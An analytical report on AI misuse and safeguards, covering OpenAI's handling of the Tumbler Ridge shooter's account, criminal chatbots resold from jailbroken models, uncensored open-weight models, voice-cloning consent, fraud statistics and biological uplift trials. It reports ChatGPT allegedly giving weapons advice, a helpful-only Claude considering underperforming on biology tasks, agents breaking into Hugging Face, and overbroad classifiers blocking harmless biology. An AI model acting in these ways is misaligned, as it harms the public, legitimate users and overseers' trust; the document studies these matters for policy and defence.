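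Seek Your Sounds quotes OpenAI's rule at the time as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it had found no sign of credible or imminent planning. Imminence is a poor requirement for this kind of violence, because someone may think about an attack for months before setting a date. If investigators had found a detailed plan for the following February, they could still have concluded that it wasn't imminent.

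The shooter got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). If a company can't recognise banned users who return, a ban can make monitoring worse, because the new account starts with no history of violent conversations.

ChatGPT may also have failed to refuse the attacker's requests. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report from November alleging that ChatGPT gave the attacker advice about weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If the report is accurate, the chatbot was still helping her after the company had judged her too dangerous to keep as a user.

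The public can't yet check how clear the warning signs were. The B.C. government (2026) refers to "explicit, flagged threats", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. The full conversations would show whether the company had a bad rule or misapplied a reasonable one. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, but the company is challenging the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

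### What Canada asked for and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting but was slower to tell the provincial government. Seek Your Sounds reports that company representatives met provincial officials the day after the attack for a meeting arranged before it, and did not mention their concerns about the attacker's conversations. The next day, they asked for an RCMP contact.

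The earlier ban became public on 20 February. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa to explain when the company reports users. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* says ministers were disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, replied to Solomon in a letter on 26 February. OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence (Reuters, *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures*, 2026). The Logic quotes O'Leary as saying that, under the new rules, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today.

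OpenAI had made its threshold "more flexible" several months before the letter, according to Global News. If the new threshold was in force before the shooting, the company might have caught this case by reviewing the accounts it had already banned.

Solomon later asked for such a review. After speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the minister said the company would re-examine old cases and report those that met the new standard to the RCMP. But BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI confirmed it was strengthening its criteria and improving how its systems consider local context, and did not specifically confirm the review. The review matters because a rule that covers only future alerts would not lead the company to report a dangerous user it banned last year.

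Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. The province is considering legal action. The family of a badly wounded child has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT assisted the attacker and that the company knew about her long-range planning. Some of the US state suits against OpenAI make similar accusations about violence.

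Nobody can say whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to find her, take the warning seriously and have legal grounds to act, and she would still have had almost eight months to carry out an attack. But the police could have compared the conversations with information that OpenAI lacked, such as earlier calls to the house or access to guns.

### Missed warnings and false reports

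OpenAI says it avoids reporting too many users partly because a police visit can be distressing. Very few users are planning an attack, so most alerts will be false, as with classifiers for other rare requests.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. An automated detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It therefore flags 45 planners and about 100,000 other people. In general, the share of alerts that are correct is

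*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of users who are planning an attack, *s* is the share of planners the detector catches and *f* is the share of other users it wrongly flags. Here the result is 0.045%, or about one correct alert in 2,200, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of users correctly.

Human investigators can screen out most of the false alerts, but the threshold for reporting determines how many people planning attacks they also screen out. The table continues the invented example, comparing a strict rule that requires an imminent threat with a more flexible one that doesn't.

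| Stage (illustrative numbers) | Planners identified | Other people identified | Share who are planners | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alerts | 45 | 100,000 | 0.045% | 5 |
| Reports to police, strict rule | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 41 |
| Reports to police, flexible rule | 36 | 1,000 | 3.5% | 14 |

Under the flexible rule, police learn of 27 more planners and receive 900 more reports about other people, or about 33 for each extra planner. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on what the police do. If an officer calls a teenager's parents and asks about guns in the house, 33 unnecessary calls seem worth making for a chance to stop a massacre. But sending armed officers to the home of someone in a mental-health crisis could get that person killed. Frequent reports might also discourage people with violent thoughts from talking about them, including some whom a good response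 would calm.

These figures are a strong argument against sending automated alerts straight to the police, but they do much less to justify OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to make a report. The company had already considered reporting the case and judged the conversations serious enough for a ban. The share of users in such cases who are really planning an attack is unknown, but it must be far higher than among all users or all automated alerts, so a flexible reporting rule for this small group would add relatively few false reports.

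Companies could replace the invented numbers with real ones. Meta says it contacted police forces around the world more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks. That shows reporting is feasible on a large scale, but not how many of the threats were credible or how many attackers the company missed. Companies could count the credible threats if police forces told them what became of each report. To count the missed attackers, they would have to check known attackers against past accounts, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge.

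Neither monitoring nor a ban can reach someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

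## Fraud and hacking with unrestricted tools

A scammer refused by a mainstream chatbot can look for a tool that won't refuse. Criminals sell each other chatbots advertised as unrestricted, hobbyists publish open-weight language models they have altered to stop refusing, and some companies clone voices without checking whether the speaker agreed. It is hard to tell how much crime these tools add, because much of the work in a fraud is ordinary writing, translation and web design, which mainstream products will do for almost anyone.

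### Chatbots sold to criminals

Sellers began advertising chatbots for criminal use within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They said that WormGPT, the best known, and its successors had no limits, and often claimed that they had extra training on hacking material.

*Malla* (2024), an early study of this market, collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023 and found 14 commercial services. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, reports that *Malla* covered 212 services running on eight underlying models. The larger figure presumably includes the free projects that *Malla* also examined. Most sellers had put a new name on somebody else's model. In 2024, people who said they had developed one much-publicised criminal chatbot admitted on a forum that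 they had done this. They wrote that anyone could get equal or better results from the free model behind it or from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

Some newer products also rely on jailbroken commercial models. In early 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox was one of them, although its sellers present it as an independent model. The commercial model makers' safeguards therefore still affect Xanthorox's customers. If the makers block the jailbreaks or close the sellers' accounts, the criminal service stops working, at least until the sellers find a replacement.

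In November 2025, Google said that the underground market for AI tools had matured that year, with several products for malware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Adverts are weak evidence of what these products can do, and the security company Sophos did not validate the sellers' claims when it collected examples of AI tools advertised to criminals in 2026. Hughes and colleagues found that most forum discussion of criminal chatbots consisted of requests for free access and speculation about the future. They found no significant evidence that novices had used the chatbots successfully, and interest had declined since early 2024.

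### Altered language models

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI-security company 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour. The count covers January 2024 to early March 2026. Other users had turned these models into 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards.

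*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on the site, or about 1.7%. The number of new altered models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The study's total is higher than 10a Labs' count of originals, perhaps because it includes copies, so the difference between the two totals doesn't measure growth. Both studies used software to identify altered models. 10a Labs had an AI model classify each candidate once, and nobody checked the results by hand.

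Altered models are a small part of what people share. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about 2 million models of all kinds on Hugging Face. The 12,360 entries that 10a Labs found would be about 0.6% of that number, even counting copies, merged models and training data.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads per altered model, which implies about 179 million in total. A typical model has probably had far fewer than the average, because downloads are concentrated in a few models. The tenth most popular had more than 2.5 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of the total.

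As with the image models on Civitai, download counts don't measure how many people use a model. An automated system may download the same file hundreds of times, and one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people through an app.

People may want a model that doesn't refuse for lawful purposes, such as violent fiction, sexual role-play or questions they would rather not send to a company. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend altered models. General-purpose chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing programs 16% each. The company classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Classing none as harmless seems too harsh on the document-processing programs. The applications had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or roughly seven each, so most probably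 had few users, and even one written for fraud may never have been used to defraud anyone.

Altered models don't always comply, either. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study in which they went along with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so Hugging Face could probably slow the supply by acting against a few prolific users. It could not take back the copies people already have. One of the three accounts later disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs says copies of its models still exist elsewhere.

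### Voice cloning without proof of consent

Refusals do little to prevent voice fraud because the words are often innocent. "Mum, I've had an accident" could be a line from an audiobook or the start of a scam. The obvious safeguard is to check that the voice's owner has agreed to have it cloned.

In March 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which summarises its test of six products. The testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to do so, IT Brew (2025) reports. With these four products, the testers easily made clones from publicly accessible audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Descript required them to read out and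 record a consent statement. Resemble AI also had a way of confirming consent, but Consumer Reports considered neither company's method foolproof.

A tick-box confirming consent does not stop a user who is willing to lie. It may help the company argue that the user deceived it, although Consumer Reports thinks products with such minimal safeguards may already violate consumer-protection law. Banning swindlers is also hard when they can register again. Claburn notes in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address. Even Descript, which had a stronger consent check, could therefore hardly identify its users.

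The test showed what the products required of users but could not measure how many scammers used them. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that some information came from the companies themselves, and that not all of them replied. The results are also 21 months old, and no comparable retest seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether the four weaker products now check consent. Since the test, the EU has begun requiring providers to mark generated audio as artificial, but a provider can comply without asking for the speaker's consent.

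### Fraud losses and the share that involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, reports AI-related fraud separately for the first time. The shares in the table are calculated from its figures.

| Type of crime | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
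| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI says swindlers use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to make videos of celebrities endorsing fake opportunities. Losses to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice may imitate a relative in trouble, were much smaller, at just over $5 million.

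The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes a given scam more profitable, because investment fraud, which is expensive for its victims, accounts for 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. People aged 60 and over suffered 39% of AI-related losses, close to their 37% share of all losses.

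The 4.3% could be too low or too high. The FBI's category depends on what victims report, and someone who never suspected that a voice or a letter was made with AI won't mention it. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, and cites the large gap between total investment losses and AI-related ones. That gap is weak evidence, since much of it may come from scams that didn't use AI. Some complaints may inflate the figure by mentioning AI only because the swindler promised profits from an "AI trading system" that didn't exist.

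Even a correct share would not show how much money victims lost because of AI, since some of these scams would have worked with a handwritten script. The figures also don't identify the product used, which could be an altered model, a criminal chatbot or a free account with a mainstream company. And because the FBI has no comparable AI figure for earlier years, its data don't show how much AI contributed to the 26% rise in total losses since 2024.

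### Disappointment on the forums, alarm in the threat reports

Hughes and colleagues went through 97,895 threads about AI from cybercrime forums, dating from ChatGPT's release to December 2025. They read 3,203 closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later added material up to July 2026.

Researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little change in hacking. AI saved time for people who could already program, while novices often couldn't tell what was wrong with the code it gave them. Many novices didn't need it anyway, because ready-made attack scripts already circulated on hacking forums. AI made more difference to schemes that depend on volume, such as spam websites, social-media bots and some romance scams, though some romance scammers complained that potential victims were now talking to chatbots instead.

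*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, found a similar division. Users routinely discussed AI for preparing fraud, but only 8 of more than 1,000 AI-related events involved carrying out the fraud or extracting the money. Fraudsters may say less about those two stages, but that would not explain why they discussed other methods for them and hardly mentioned AI.

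Companies' threat reports describe more serious misuse. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, that Google's analysts believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication but still required a valid login. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but Google may have prevented that by finding it first. Google inferred AI's role from the style of the code, which included an invented severity score, and doesn't believe the criminals used its own Gemini model.

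In September, Google warned that AI was giving attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026). Two months later, it reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. It described systems that examine software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes, and build an attack on that flaw without human involvement (quoted in Mancini, 2026). The targets are organisations that haven't installed the update yet. Markovic (2026) attributes this to one framework, so it is too early to say how common such attacks are.

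Hughes and colleagues describe a report in which Anthropic said that cyber-espionage groups had used coding assistants to run existing open-source hacking tools on a larger scale. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate.

Neither kind of evidence is neutral or complete. Hughes and colleagues argue that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and outsiders usually can't examine the companies' data. Google announced the "era of autonomous attacks" in a statement that also promoted its own AI defence products. But the forum researchers could see only places that anyone can join, where professional gangs and state hackers have little reason to describe their methods. The researchers reply that a method that really worked would have produced tutorials and a resale market, as earlier ones did. This argument is convincing for petty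 cybercrime, but much less so for a gang that profits from keeping its tools to itself.

The two accounts also agree more than they first appear to. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in the company's statement that the autonomous attacks don't use "groundbreaking methods" but exploit unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale. The forum study likewise found that AI was used more to automate attacks than to invent new ones. The main disagreement is over whether AI lets unskilled people do what only experts could do before. Evidence from the forums suggests that it mostly hadn't by July 2026. That could change quickly, because an agent that carries out an entire attack requires much less skill from its user than a chatbot that writes code for the user to fix. Frontier agents can already carry out such attacks, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face that same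 month.

### A weaker unrestricted model or a stronger guarded one

Suppose a guarded model does a share *g* of an offender's tasks well when it doesn't refuse, and an unrestricted model does a share *u* well. If the guarded model refuses a share *r* of the tasks, regardless of difficulty, it is still the better choice when

(1 − *r*)*g* > *u*, or equivalently *r* < 1 − *u*/*g*

Suppose the guarded model succeeds at 80% of the tasks it attempts and the unrestricted one at 40%. The offender then does better with the guarded model as long as it refuses fewer than half of the tasks. If the unrestricted model's success rate rises to 72%, that threshold falls to a tenth.

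Offenders' behaviour suggests that models with safeguards were still better than unrestricted ones in the first half of 2026. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users had widely adopted Claude for programming since January, mostly for generic code. They also describe an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots, and scammers who sell other forum users fake access to Claude. Google's May report describes attackers who register accounts automatically and abuse free trials to get premium models. People would be unlikely to go to this trouble if a free altered model worked as well.

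Refusals only partly hinder attackers because so many of their requests look innocent. According to the same Google report, attackers most often use AI for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. A company is more likely to detect fraud from an account's behaviour, such as thousands of similar messages or a series of fake identities, than from any single request.

Safeguards seem to work better against openly criminal requests. Forum users complained after late 2024 that jailbreaks for mainstream products were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some turned to offline open models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but found them slower, demanding on hardware and generally much worse. These complaints are some of the best evidence for refusals because they come from the people refusals are meant to stop. Hughes and colleagues conclude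 that safeguards put novices to enough trouble and expense to limit large-scale misuse, even though determined people get past them.

The advantage of guarded models probably shrinks as open-weight models improve, but at different speeds for different crimes. A small unrestricted model can already write a persuasive phishing email, so a better model adds little. Finding a new flaw in a company's software is much harder, and the strongest models help more with that. The altered models in circulation are mostly small. 10a Labs found that 41% of them had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. A petty fraudster is therefore probably using a much weaker model than the best open-weight one, but a well-funded gang can rent the computers to run a large model.

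An offender can also use both, giving innocent-looking tasks to a mainstream chatbot and the rest to an altered model. If the chatbot would refuse a task, the offender loses only the difference in quality between the two models on that task. Running the rest on a home computer also hides it from the chatbot's provider, which could otherwise close the account or pass evidence to the police.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what customers pay for fake nudes as a measure of how well image safeguards work. Researchers could also track the prices of illicit chatbot accounts. If criminals stopped paying for these accounts while altered open models remained free, that would suggest the open models had become good enough to replace them.

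### The case for open weights

The forum study itself shows why researchers want open-weight models. Hughes and colleagues had to sort nearly 98,000 threads containing sensitive material about identifiable communities, so they ran an open-weight OpenAI model on their own equipment to keep the data under their control. The model took four days, and its results were mediocre. About 80% of the threads it selected were relevant, but it nearly always put them in the wrong detailed category. A cloud service might have done better, but using one would have meant sending the posts to another company. Hospitals and law firms have similar reasons to keep their data in-house.

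Unrestricted tools also help defenders, because security staff have to study malware and attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and a cautious chatbot may refuse to help. 10a Labs found 257 security tools among the applications built on altered models. Some are plainly for criminals, but a program that can break into a network can also be used to test it with the owner's permission. Google uses its own AI agents, Big Sleep and CodeMender, to find and repair flaws, while a small security team has to work within the restrictions of another company's model.

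These arguments support open weights more strongly than they support removing refusals. Hughes and colleagues got the privacy they needed from an ordinary open-weight model. Only the defensive work gives a clear reason for fewer refusals, and mainstream providers could meet part of that need by giving verified security professionals less restricted models.

For fraud and ordinary hacking, the evidence so far doesn't justify restricting open-weight models in general. Offenders have mostly preferred mainstream products, so the restriction would inconvenience many legitimate users without removing offenders' main source of help. Stricter account checks at mainstream providers and real consent checks for cloned voices would probably prevent more fraud. The argument against restriction is weaker for biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill very many people.

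## Biological weapons: trials with the safeguards switched off

A biological attack could kill very many people, but researchers can study how much a chatbot would help an attacker without endangering anyone. They give volunteers a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse, and have them write a plan, answer questions or do supervised laboratory work. A control group attempts the same task with only the internet, so these trials provide some of the best-controlled evidence on the harms that safeguards target.

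If volunteers did badly with an ordinary chatbot, the model might have lacked the knowledge or refused to share it. A helpful-only model shows roughly what an attacker would get if every safeguard failed, but it isn't an exact upper limit. Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only version of its Claude Mythos 5 model considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic also found that the finished versions of two older models did better than the helpful-only versions on one virology test.

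### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Researchers usually give it as a ratio,

*U* = *m* / *c*

where *m* is the average score or success rate with the model and *c* is the control group's. Suppose that 10 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 25 of 100 succeed when they also have a model. The uplift is 2.5. It would also be 2.5 if two people succeeded in one group and five in the other, but luck could easily explain a difference of three people.

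The risk of an attack doesn't rise in proportion to uplift, because an attacker faces other obstacles. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### The main trials

Anthropic has run planning exercises with several Claude models, most recently for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation Active Site, tested beginners in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested beginners at a computer.

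| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Write a weapons plan in up to two days | Internet only | Off |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 12 biologists with PhDs | Write a laboratory protocol in 16 hours | Six biologists with internet only | Off |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Five teams of three | Write an attack scenario | None | Off |
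| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Five biologists, each with an AI expert | Plan a defence against an invented crop disease | Specialists against generalists, all with the model | Generally off |
| Hong and colleagues, several models, summer 2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Internet only | Classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues, several models, 2025 | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | Internet only | On |

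### Plans on paper

In the Opus 4 trial, the consultancy Deloitte graded the participants' weapons plans. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% for participants with only the internet, 42% for those with Sonnet 4 (1.70 times the internet-only score) and 63% for those with Opus 4 (2.53 times). All the participants still made critical errors.

Anthropic regarded an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable and one of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic released it with stronger safeguards, explaining that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. The small groups justified that caution. The internet and Opus 4 groups' scores each had a margin of 13 percentage points. If this describes the uncertainty in the averages, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12).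 Combining the extremes exaggerates the range, but a more careful calculation would probably still include values above 2.8.

The next trials involved people with more expertise. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists without weapons experience to write a protocol for a difficult published procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Biologists who used the model averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than those who had only the internet, and the best protocol had two. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The model also wrote five protocols on its own, which averaged 4.0 failures, so the biologists seem to have added little.

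Biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, while an earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model probably wasn't worse, since each group had only ten people and the Opus 4.5 users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

In June 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to teams that each included a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. The trial had no internet-only group for comparison, so the reported uplift reflects only the participants' opinions.

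The models did best in a defensive exercise in which biologists worked with AI experts to protect a crop from an invented disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. There were too few teams for the change of winner to mean much. Both exercises suggest that the model gives a general biologist much of a specialist's knowledge, at least for planning.

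The September exercise used a model from the second half of 2026, but every participant had access to it. No developer or outside group seems to have published a trial that compares such a recent model with the internet alone.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that modelled parts of a procedure for making a virus. They had safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers turned off the models' safety classifiers but do not describe the models as helpful-only, so the models may still have refused some requests.

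Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift is

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

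Other results favoured the models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.059). An analysis that the researchers added later, combining all the tasks, estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is more likely than none, but a very large one is unlikely for these people and these models. Active Site draws much the same conclusion in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

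### Questions and tasks on a computer

The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked in only one condition.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to about 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 17% is only 3.4 times 5%, so the published figure is probably a ratio of odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. With the rounded percentages, that ratio is

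(0.17/0.83) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 3.9

The interval is well above 1 either way, so the models clearly helped. On three of the four task sets with an expert comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did even better when they answered alone, which suggests that novices sometimes ignored good answers or made them worse.

The models still had their safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. This suggests that the safeguards of 2025 worked poorly, although many of the test questions may have looked like ordinary study questions, which a narrow filter should allow. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stronger protection.

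### Why the results differ

A model can supply most of what someone needs for a computer task, and the person only has to recognise the answer and pass it on. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A written plan can earn partial credit, so its score can more than double even if the plan still wouldn't work. Soon after Opus 4 came out, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) questioned whether developers' tests measured the danger from amateurs.

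Laboratory work is less forgiving because every step has to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where each *p* is the chance of getting through one step. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance at each of three steps, and so a 12.5% chance of finishing. A model that raises two of these chances to 80% raises the total to 32%. If it also gives bad advice that halves the chance at the third step, the total falls back to 16%, and most of the benefit disappears.

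Bad advice did hold back participants in the Active Site trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for a task that began with choosing materials on a computer. The original study had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) completed the task, suggesting that the hands-on work was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate in the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%. Those 29 may have been the more capable participants, in which case the others would have succeeded less often even with good advice.

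Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poor prompts better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift today, but a new trial would have to confirm it, because novices can mishandle even correct advice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

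Biosecurity researchers disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that it is a weak barrier because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their team's laboratory experience. In the Active Site trial, however, about 94% of the beginners failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. An attacker could practise for longer or already have training, but would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the separate steps, which the trial did not require.

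The null result is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn untrained people into competent laboratory workers within two months. It is weak evidence about beginners using late-2026 models, and almost no evidence about trained scientists, whom the trial excluded.

### Classifiers, account checks and filtered data

The main biological safeguard on Anthropic's consumer chatbots is a classifier. The version for Opus 4 looked for the long series of specific questions that someone building a weapon might ask, according to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that some weapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that the company was not trying to block everything.

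In its report on these safeguards, Anthropic also lists access controls, later review of conversations, and intelligence about possible attackers. It tests the classifiers with automated sets of prompts and with people who try to get forbidden answers. Some people get past such safeguards, so the company pays outsiders to report weaknesses and has a procedure for fixing them quickly.

Anthropic widened the restrictions in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. New classifiers cover advanced research biology, and questions that trigger them go to a less capable Claude model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, while scientists Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos with fewer biological restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the risk of cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as the reason for the separate Fable models.

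Monitoring can catch people whom a test with novices would miss. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). There were five cases, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). Such research doesn't prove that anyone intended to make a weapon. Gounder notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily, and the frontier-safety laws let each company choose its own safeguards.

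When developers filter specialised biology out of a model's training data, retraining the model to stop refusing doesn't restore the missing knowledge. But someone could still train the model on that material or supply the relevant papers in a prompt, and the filtering also makes the model less useful to biologists with legitimate questions. None of the human trials above compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one.

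The trials also fail to measure how much protection the other safeguards provide, because none of them gives one group a guarded model and another group the same model unguarded. A third group would solve this. If *h* is the score with the helpful-only model, *g* the score with the guarded one and *c* the score with the internet alone, the share of the uplift that the safeguards remove is

(*h* − *g*) / (*h* − *c*)

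In the Opus 4 trial, the group using the model without safeguards scored 63% and the control group scored 25%. If another group had used the model with safeguards and scored 35% (a hypothetical figure), the safeguards would have removed 28 of the 38 points of uplift, or about 74%.

### The cost to biologists

Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines or study disease. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it admitted that the model's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes caught harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the newsletter writer thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model.

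A low overall rate of flagged queries, such as the 0.05% for Anthropic's newer classifiers, can hide this problem because most users never ask about advanced biology. If one query in 1,000 were about advanced biology, and every flag fell on those queries, the classifier would interrupt half of them. Companies should therefore publish the rate for biologists separately.

Switching to a weaker model burdens users less than a refusal, because they still get an answer. Vetting reduces the burden further for scientists who pass it, though passing will probably be easier for a researcher at a well-known university than for a student or a small laboratory in a poorer country. The remaining burden seems acceptable for questions that could help cause a pandemic, but it is much harder to justify for routine biology.

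### Guarded and open-weight models

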